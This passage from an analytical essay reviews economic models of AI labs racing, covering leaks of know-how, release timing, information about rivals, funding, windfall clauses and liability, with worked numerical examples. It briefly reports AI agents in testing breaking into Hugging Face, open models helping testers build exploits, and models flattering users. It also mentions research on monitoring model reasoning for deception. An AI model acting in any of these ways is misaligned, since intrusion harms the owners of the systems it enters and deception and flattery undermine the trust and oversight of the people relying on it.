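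A leak could cancel its own benefit if it brought in enough new labs. In the simple calculation, if half of every head start leaks away and the prize and each lab's stake stay the same, the hurdle is 4.5% for three labs and 6.9% for five, and it takes seven labs to push it above the original 8.3%. But this assumes that seven labs create no more danger in total than three would at the same pace. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises because there are more places where something can go wrong. This holds in all the cases he calculates, which go up to five labs.

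### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

Shared know-how also makes labs' models more alike, which affects how soon labs release them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or spend one period testing it. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the damage and withdraws the product. If both products turn out to be safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

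Here is an example with invented numbers. A safe product earns its seller 100 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its seller 116. Each product has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and one period of testing would show for certain whether it is. If only one firm releases now, it expects to lose 8 in the first period (50 − 58). But if both products are safe, it will have 70% of the market in the second period instead of 50%, which is worth an extra 20.

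If the two products are unrelated, there is a 25% chance that both are safe, so going first is worth 5. If they use the same technology, either both are safe or neither is, so the chance that both are safe rises to 50% and going first is worth 10. When the rival also releases now, the firms split the first period's expected loss, so each loses 4 rather than 8. A firm that waited while its rival released would fall behind in the second period, so the 5 or 10 still counts in favor of releasing now. The table gives a firm's net gain from releasing now instead of waiting.

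| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated products | −3 | +1 |
| Same technology | +2 | +6 |

If the firms' products are unrelated, the game has two equilibria. Both firms wait if each expects the other to wait, and both release if each fears missing out. If the products use the same technology, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Yet the firms would earn more in total if both waited, because releasing early loses them a combined 8 and only changes how they divide the later profits.

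Similar technology can also encourage waiting. If testing misses many dangers, a firm can learn more by letting its rival release first and watching what happens. When the products are identical, it can learn everything it wants to know from the rival's experience. Choi and colleagues find that firms may then wait more than is best for their combined profits, because each hopes the other will take the risk. Good private testing removes this reason to wait, so better tests don't always lead to later releases.

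This seems to conflict with Gan's result that sharing everything removes the contest, but a firm that publishes its research can still keep other advantages of going first. Choi and colleagues attribute the advantage of going first partly to user data and the cost of switching products. If such advantages are large in AI, labs could share all their know-how and still rush to release.

The model leaves out an important kind of danger because it assumes that a product can cause harm only after release and that withdrawing it ends the harm. But AI agents still in testing broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and nobody can withdraw an AI model once its weights are on thousands of computers.

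### Models that nobody can take back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make users install a fix or stop them from removing safeguards. Some safeguards are weak to begin with. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped testers develop attacks without refusing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM 5.3, also Chinese, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

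Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his estimate of what open source achieves does not include the harm people could do with open models. A policy that slowed the labs could still give more people access to powerful AI.

Fast copying also weakens a leading lab's reason to hold back a dangerous model. If an open model will have the same dangerous capability in four months, a lab that withholds its own model loses sales and gives the world about four months to prepare. That time can be very useful if people spend it fixing software, but it is a smaller benefit than keeping the capability out of circulation for good.

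### Why labs share safety know-how

Labs have less to fear from sharing safety know-how, and may gain from it directly, because a disaster at one lab can hurt them all. In Gan's baseline, a lab's two rivals account for about 0.92 of the cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the lab gave them a method that cut their part of the hazard by 3%, its own expected payoff would rise by about 2.8%, as much as if the lab had arrived a month sooner. A lab that sees little danger would see much less value in sharing the method.

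Rival labs may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive at every lab would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if no lab changed speed. But the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the extra speed cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

Safety methods can also make models more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, trained AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. They wanted to teach systems things that are hard to specify in a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a model trained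 this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, and the race among today's labs intensified soon afterward.

Tests for dangerous behavior probably speed up capability research less. Developers can use almost any test to find and fix faults in a product, but learning how to catch a model deceiving its testers doesn't teach a lab how to build a stronger one. These tests are therefore good candidates for sharing, and the labs have shared some.

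In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. Wired reported that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies could evidently cooperate on safety while guarding their commercial secrets.

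Researchers from several labs also wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposes that developers monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and warns that future training methods could make this reasoning unreadable. Two of its lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked outside the big labs at the time. OpenAI later hired both, and they were among the three safety staff it fired in October 2026. While outside the big labs, they resembled the public innovators in Dasaratha's model, such as government-funded academics with no reason to keep secrets, who can carry ideas between firms that would not share them directly.

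Labs now share some information through formal channels. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan points out that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns and that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results of their audits.

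It's hard to know how much any of this has reduced the danger. The published results show that labs found faults in each other's models, but not how often a lab changed its training or delayed a release because of what another lab told it.

Protecting capability know-how can also hinder outside safety research. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This prevents rivals from training on the reasoning, but it also prevents outside researchers from searching it for signs of deception.

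## Does knowing how far rivals have got make labs more careful?

A lab can find out how far ahead a rival is without learning any of its methods. It can look at benchmark scores and new products, listen to gossip, or hire the rival's staff. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic knows roughly what Google's unreleased models could do when they left, even if they never say how those models were trained.

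In Gan's model, knowing how far rivals have got would change nothing, because the labs are identical and each chooses its pace only once. In other models it has a large effect and can make labs either more or less careful.

### A race that the strongest team always wins

The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes one 30% of the time. The losing teams do no harm, whatever their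 safety levels.

µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by raising its capability by half of the full range.

Enmity, written e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

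If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses 0.5.

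If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety most. A weak team rarely wins, so it seldom faces the danger of its own AI and loses little by taking more risk. Somewhat stronger teams then have to cut safety too to stay ahead of them. With two teams and full enmity, each team's safety level is half its capability, up to the maximum of 1.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. At full enmity, it would accept any chance of success, however small, rather than lose. The leader is therefore secure only if it cuts its safety level to the size of the gap, so that the second team could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. If the top two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the probability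 of disaster is 90%. With less enmity, the second team gives up sooner, so the leader can choose a higher safety level, equal to the gap divided by the level of enmity, e.

The formulas in the report give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
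| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case. At full enmity, making capabilities public is never safer than keeping them private, and it is more dangerous once µ is above 1. But when enmity is lower and capability doesn't matter much, public information is safer than private, as in the third row of the table. The report's abstract leaves out this exception, stating that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

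Which setting is safer depends on µ because the winner is reckless under different conditions in each. With private information, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so private information is then safer.

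More competitors don't always increase the risk. In this model, with private information, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. In Gan's main model, by contrast, every new lab makes the race worse.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI organizations in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs have since learned much about both that they can't unlearn.

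### When the weaker lab can win

The leader in this model is certain to win, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but gives the weaker side a chance of winning. The paper is about two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics applies equally well to two labs.

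Each side's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. A one-point lead in performance multiplies a side's odds of winning by e^m, where m is the decisiveness of the race and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), not enmity. As m becomes very large, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins.

Telling the two sides about each other's capability has two opposite effects. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less. If they learn that they are close, they cut corners to get ahead. Solving the model's equations with enmity at 0.9 gives these probabilities of disaster when capabilities are public:

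| Decisiveness (m) | The two sides are level | One is a full point more capable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

A side that is a full point more capable takes every precaution in both rows. The remaining danger comes from the weaker side, which cuts corners and sometimes wins. It wins less often in the more decisive race, so the risk is lower there. Evenly matched rivals, however, become far more reckless as the race gets more decisive.

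Before the capabilities are known, we can't say which effect will matter more, so we have to average over all the possible gaps. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6, though the exact crossing point depends on enmity and on the range of capabilities. Neither is ever safer than complete ignorance in that simulation.

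Lower decisiveness favors public information because it affects close rivals most. When two sides are level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 0.01 × m/4, which is 5 percentage points when m is 20 but only 1 point when m is 4. Rivals who know they are level therefore become much more careful as the race gets less decisive. When capabilities are secret, most of the danger comes from sides that know they are weak and suspect that their rival is well ahead. A small cut in safety does little for their chances whether m is high or low, so they adjust their safety more slowly as decisiveness falls.

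Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause harm. This seems closer to AI, since a losing lab's agents could also break into somebody's servers during a test. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. Suppose that neither side knows its capability and enmity is 0.9. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both sides choose safety levels 45% lower than they would if only the winner's mattered (unless they would have been fully safe with room to spare).

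History offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The country built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. An honest Soviet count might have prevented some of this buildup. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that a close rival had just passed them, and they hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The missile case is also a poor fit because it was mainly a race to build more weapons, not a choice between speed and safety.

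### When a lab warns its rivals

A lab that announces a danger often also reveals its progress, because it usually has to build a dangerous model before it can show that the model is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that the head of OpenAI later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

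That remark illustrates the problem in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper about two competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. The rival has reason to suspect that the evidence exaggerates the danger, since frightening a competitor might slow it down. Both labs also wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. As a result, even a compelling warning may not get them to act together.

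A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence makes this worse, because its rival learns to distrust whatever the lab shares. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost check the evidence itself. If that is right, a lab far ahead of the others may find it hardest to convince them, even though it is likely to see new dangers first.

Ding's model assumes that outsiders can verify every warning, so the sender's honesty is not in doubt. A warning can still backfire, because a rival may conclude from it that the sender is ahead and work faster to catch up.

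In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs that find a dangerous capability have also reached an important technical milestone. A rival wants to speed up if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the lab has reached the milestone. If the law made every lab publish such findings, the rival would put the chance at 70% and always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, labs that have reached the milestone stay silent more often, because they lose more if the rival speeds up. 18% of them issue a warning, compared with 28% of the other labs. After a warning, the rival therefore puts the chance at exactly 60%, which leaves it indifferent, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings.

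In the model, a lab's warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if its only reason for issuing them is to make that accident less likely. The lab shares the danger, so it would issue a warning only if it expected the defenders' work to outweigh the effect of a faster rival. Warnings may not reduce the risk if labs also gain something else from them, such as publicity or a subsidy. With a large enough subsidy in the example, the rival speeds up after every warning and the risk of an accident rises. I think publicity is a worry too, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it.

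Private warnings to defenders work much better. When Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches somewhat fewer defenders, some of the advanced labs use it. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Much of this benefit depends on the channel not leaking, which is hard to ensure in an industry whose staff move between competitors so often.

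### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the July 2026 study mentioned earlier, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants raced in pairs, each running an imaginary company.

In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the payment for a single round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

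| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of unsafe choices, from round two on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose the unsafe option, but they found no sign of that. They added the 10% group later. Its players were less careful than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

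After seeing that their predictions had failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in an exploratory analysis. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one were about 2.4 times as high. For example, a player who would otherwise make the unsafe choice half the time would make it about 70% of the time.

The paper also reports that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored players' first choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern seemed to disappear or reverse. In the simplest analysis that included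 position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option, possibly because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

The experiment can't show whether information makes people more careful, because every player could see the rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk. Testing that would need a group of players who couldn't see how far their rivals had got. The results do suggest that when people can see this information, they mostly notice whether their rival is taking risks.

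In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average shares of unsafe choices ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for people. A separate check on another model found that it could recite the rules but often lost track of the state of the race, so these results are weak evidence of how labs behave.

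### What today's labs know about each other

Labs today are between the private and public cases. They can test each other's released models but not the stronger ones that rivals haven't released, and outsiders publish estimates of how many chips each lab has. A lab therefore knows fairly well where its rivals were some months ago but has to guess where they are now. Leaks and recruits from rival labs improve the guess, though a rumor can make a rival seem further ahead than it is.

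A lab can redirect its work quickly when it hears a rumor that a rival is ahead. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that somebody else had made a breakthrough. This was a race for a mathematical result, and nothing suggests that OpenAI cut safety work to enter it.

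According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, whether publishing more about unreleased models would make labs more careful depends on decisiveness. Their measure of it, m, can be roughly compared with Gan's because both use the same kind of formula. If a lab could save a year by dropping all its safety work, Gan's baseline figure of 0.075 a month would correspond to an m of 12 × 0.075, or 0.9. That is far below 6, so public information would be the safer case. For m to reach 6, each month of head start would have to multiply a lab's odds by about 1.65, instead of the 1.08 in Gan's baseline.

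I put little weight on this. Nobody has measured decisiveness, and at an m of 0.9, two evenly matched labs in the Emery-Xu model would not cut safety at all, which is hard to reconcile with how labs behave. Either the race is more decisive than Gan's figure implies, or labs cut safety for reasons the model leaves out, such as the harm that losers can do.

The benefit of disclosure also depends on who learns what. A lab that is a year behind might stop rushing if it knew the true gap. The leading labs already know they are fairly close, so more exact figures would do less to calm them, and one of them might learn that it could take the lead by testing slightly less. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that labs have more trouble sustaining a slowdown when they can hide their internal capabilities from each other.

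Labs could also publish more about their precautions, such as how long they tested a model and what would have made them delay it. Neither the Armstrong model nor the Emery-Xu model covers this kind of disclosure, because in both, each side chooses its safety level without seeing the other's. The players in the experiment could see each other's choices and tended to match them, whether safe or unsafe. A lab that published a record of rushed testing might therefore only encourage its rivals to rush.

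## Does more money buy speed or safety?

A lab that hears a rival is close can respond only with the chips and staff it can pay for. More money lets it build faster, but also lets it test its models for longer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work.

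In the model, a firm can spend each dollar on speed or safety, but not both. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of getting to AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the conditional risk, which is the probability that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe.

### Splitting the same money among more labs

When more firms share a fixed pool of money, they spend more of it on speed. A small example shows how this can happen. Its formulas and numbers are invented, not taken from the paper, but it has the same ingredients:

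- Each of n identical labs spends a share f of its budget on speed and the rest on safety.
- If a lab wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability f. (A lab that spends 25% on speed has a 25% risk.)
- Winning safely is worth 1, and losing a safe race is worth 0. A catastrophe costs every lab 1, whoever causes it.
- Labs discount the future at 10% a year. A lab that spent its whole budget on speed would need five years on average to reach AGI.

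Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth (1 − f)/n − f to each lab. If every lab maximizes its own payoff, discounted for the wait, the equilibrium share solves

(3n − 1)f² − (n − 1 − 4ρ)f − ρ = 0

where ρ is the discount rate times the years a lab would need at full speed, here 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

If one lab has a pool of money big enough for two such labs, it spends 18% on speed. Two labs sharing the same pool spend 23%, and six sharing it spend 27%. The average wait for AGI falls from about 14 years with one lab to 11 with two and 9 with six.

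Smaller labs gain proportionally more from hurrying. If one of two equal labs spends 10% more on speed, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. For one of six equal labs, the chance rises from 16.7% to 18%, a relative gain of about 8%, because its own speed is a smaller share of the total. Reduced safety hurts a lab only if it wins, so the harm relative to its chance of winning is the same in both cases.

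### Racing for something with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from AGI.

In the example, the critical number is three. Three labs each spend 25% on speed, so AGI is worth 0.75/3 − 0.25, or exactly zero, to each of them. With four labs, each spends 26% on speed and the value falls to −0.08. But a lab that quits gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. Once discounted for the wait, the value of staying in the race is −0.05 and the value of quitting is −0.16, so the lab stays.

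Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. It may help explain why some heads of AI companies invest billions in the technology while warning about it and asking for regulation.

The critical number depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for a lab compared with losing the race. In the example, it equals 2 plus the ratio of the value of winning to the harm from a catastrophe. If the harm is twice the value of winning, the critical number is 2.5, so even three labs race at a loss.

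Whether real labs are past this point depends on how bad they consider a catastrophe to be. Suppose five equal labs think the risk is 10%. Each then expects 0.9/5, or 0.18, of the prize, so AGI has negative expected value for a lab that counts a catastrophe as a loss of more than 1.8 times the prize. A lab run purely for profit is probably below that threshold, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. A founder who also counts everyone else's lives could easily be above it.

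### When more money per lab helps

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, more money also lowers the conditional risk, but above that number it raises the risk. In the table, every lab in the invented example gets four times its original budget.

| Labs | Value of AGI to each lab, original budget | Risk, original budget | Risk, four times the budget | Average wait, original budget | Average wait, four times the budget |
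|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.59 | 21% | 15% | 24 years | 8 years |
| 2 | +0.15 | 23% | 22% | 11 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 7 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 | −0.08 | 26% | 27% | 5 years | 1.2 years |
| 6 | −0.16 | 28% | 29% | 3 years | 0.7 years |

Impatience changes whether extra money goes to speed or safety. At a 10% discount rate, shortening a ten-year wait for a prize of 100 by a tenth is worth 3.9. If extra money has already cut the wait to two and a half years, shortening it by a tenth is worth only 1.9. A lab that wants AGI therefore has less reason to hurry and moves money into safety. A lab that expects AGI to leave it worse off wants to delay it. Once AGI is close, holding back delays the loss by less, so the lab spends more on speed.

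In this example, the extra money changes the wait for AGI much more than it changes the risk, except when there is only one lab, where the change in risk is larger. With two labs, it cuts the risk by less than 2 percentage points and brings AGI forward by about eight years. Other formulas would give changes in risk of different sizes. In Gan's model, safety researchers learn as time passes, so losing those years would do harm that the table doesn't include.

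UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. This conflicts with the usual advice on competition policy, and a government would have to decide which competitors could stay.

Cheaper computing power is partly like a bigger budget, since a lab can buy more with the same money. Gan cites a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, who studied compute prices and safety subsidies. In the model, racing developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance. Lower compute prices reduce the cost of both, while a safety subsidy reduces only the cost of safety.

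### New labs that bring their own money

Investors who fund a new lab usually increase the industry's total funding rather than split existing funding among more labs. This is closer to Gan's experiment, in which each new lab starts with as much computing power as the others.

| Racing labs | Share of computing power in capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
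| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

So a fourth lab raises the risk by about 6 percentage points if it lasts. We can use Gan's formulas to separate the effect of the extra rival from that of its chips. If four labs had to share the chips of three, they would still put the maximum 95% into research. Takeoff would last about 16 months instead of 14.6, and the risk would be about 79%. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the extra rival.

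Extra chips for the existing labs change even less in Gan's model. With 10% more chips each, the three labs could cut their research share from 50% to about 45% and keep the same pace and risk. They already do as much research as they want, because the chips they leave for customers add nothing to their payoff. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, money is scarce and every lab would like more. That seems closer to reality, since Anthropic says demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply.

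More rivals are not dangerous in every model. In an earlier model by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. A catastrophe happens if the most reckless player crosses an unknown threshold. In equilibrium all players choose the same level, and how reckless they are depends on

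α × (N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N)

where N is the number of players, α is how decisive the contest is, and π is the value of winning compared with the cost of a catastrophe (not Gan's π). If winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, the expression is about 0.024α for two players and 0.018α for four. Two rivals are then the worst case. By the same formula, three rivals are worse than two once winning is worth more than a catastrophe would cost.

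The models give different results because they make different assumptions about how one player adds to the danger. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else adds danger to the whole race, whether or not it wins. With many rivals, a small loosening is also less likely to decide the winner. In the invented example, a lab's carelessness matters only if that lab wins. In Gan's main model, each lab adds less danger as more labs join. Polborn's assumption is more realistic if a losing lab can also cause a catastrophe, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest.

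A new lab could also be cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first can sometimes improve the outcome, partly by making private labs more careful. Suppose a public lab joins the two private labs in the invented example, with the same budget as each of them, and spends only 10% of it on speed. It wins 17% of the time, and the overall risk falls from 23% to 21%. If the newcomer had been a third private lab, the risk would have risen to 25%. But the private labs in this example spend slightly more on speed when the public lab joins, because they have one more rival to beat, so all of the benefit comes from the races that the public lab wins.

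### When money makes winning worth more

Money can also change what labs compete for. In Gan's baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Cutting that share to a quarter has the same effect as making the race half as decisive, and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Increasing it to three quarters raises the risk to 81%.

High valuations could work like a larger prize if investors give them only to the leader. This is an interpretation, since Gan's model has no investors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI, about 75 times its annual revenue, and $80 billion for xAI, about 800 times. Both companies have grown since these early figures. The paper takes the valuations as a sign that investors expect a very large market. But a valuation doesn't show whether investors expect one lab to take that market or several to share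 it, and the incentive to race depends on that.

For example, investors might value each trailing lab at $300 billion after the race and the leader at $1.2 trillion, which is the ratio in Gan's baseline. If enthusiasm for AI doubled all these values, the ratio and the risk would stay the same. If only the leader's value changed, the prize would be three quarters of the total at $3 trillion and a quarter at $600 billion.

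Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that having firms promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI encourages safer development. The size of the effect depends on who gets the money. If the winner in Gan's baseline gave half of the prize to charity, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8% a month. If the three labs divided that half equally, the hurdle would fall to 4.5% and the risk to 49%, because losing would also be less bad for a lab.

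### Making labs pay for a catastrophe

A company that can invest now or later has what economists call a real option. Waiting is valuable because the company may learn that the project is a bad idea. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a race destroys most of this value when a catastrophe would hit both competitors.

In an invented example, a lab can deploy AGI at a cost of 10, with a 60% chance of winning a prize of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which the lab and its one rival each lose 200. The lab's expected payoff from going first is 60 − 10 − 80, or −30. If the rival goes first with an equally dangerous system, the lab's expected payoff is −80. Going first is therefore better by 50, and this would still be true if each lab lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, because the lab faces the same risk whoever goes first.

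Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which labs deploy despite a negative expected value. This range widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In the example, a lab deploys first for any prize above about 17. Deploying has a negative expected value for prizes below 150 if the loss from a catastrophe is 200, and for prizes below about 683 if the loss is 1,000.

This argument depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If one lab's waiting led the other to wait, both would get 0 instead of a loss. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops too. In Choi and colleagues' model, neither firm releases its product early once the risk is high enough. Tan replies to a similar objection that such restraint has to come before the race, and that once the race is under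 way, a lab should expect its rival to speed up.

The loss also cancels out completely only if a lab can't make its own system safer than its rival's. In the four-lab example, where labs can spend money on safety, doubling the loss from a catastrophe cuts its risk from 26% to 18%. Labs that fear a catastrophe more are more careful, though they still race at a loss.

Tan's main remedy is liability, which falls only on the lab that deployed the system and so doesn't cancel out. With two labs, the liability has to be at least twice the loss each would suffer, or 400 in the example. A lab would then go first only for a prize of at least 283. Choi and colleagues propose a different rule to align the firms' joint interest with society's. Firms should pay for the same fraction of the harm as they capture of the benefit, so if they capture a quarter of the benefit, they should pay for a quarter of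 the harm. Choi and colleagues would also reduce the advantage of going first, because liability alone doesn't stop firms from competing for it.

Both rules are hard to enforce against a lab that can't pay. A company worth 100 can't pay 400, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to collect. Tan argues that liability would still deter labs, because they can't tell whether a failure would be small or enormous. This deterrence helps with accidents a company could pay for. A government would have to collect the money for larger ones in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

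### Does money meant for safety stay there?

A grant restricted to safety work can still pay for speed, because the lab can cut its own safety spending in response. If a lab planned to spend $2 billion on safety and receives a $500 million safety grant, it can spend $1.5 billion of its own money on safety and use the other $500 million as it likes. In the invented two-lab example, if each lab gets a safety grant worth a tenth of its budget, about a fifth of the grant pays for speed. A grant changes a lab's plans more if it is larger than the lab's own safety budget, or if the funder matches each extra dollar the lab spends on safety.

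Computing power is just as easy to move between uses. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. Outsiders would also struggle to check how much went to safety, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research.

OpenAI made one of the clearest promises of this kind in 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Jan Leike later said his team couldn't get enough computing power for this work. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, alignment's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the pledge covered a fixed amount. If the total quadruples each year, 20% of the original is about 1% of the total two years later.

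Even when the money stays in safety, the racing labs in Gan's model use part of the benefit to go faster, so doubling every lab's safety share from 5% to 10% lowers the risk only from 75% to about 68%. The risk falls much further when the pace is fixed. In Gan's companion model, a regulator can keep every new capability on its original date and take extra chips for safety from customers. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the lab does more of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51%.

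Taking the chips from capability research can be better still, because it also gives safety researchers more time. Gan finds that capability research is the better source of chips when it uses more than about 64% of a lab's computing power. Anthropic may be past that point, since little of its compute spending goes to serving paying customers.

Funding is therefore most likely to help safety when a lab has few rivals, when the money doesn't depend on being ahead, and when it pays for work the lab wouldn't otherwise have done. A limit on the pace of development would keep the lab from using its new safety margin to go faster. Where no such limit exists, a funder can instead pay outside evaluators such as METR, whose budget a lab can't move into its next training run.

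## What do investors ask of labs?

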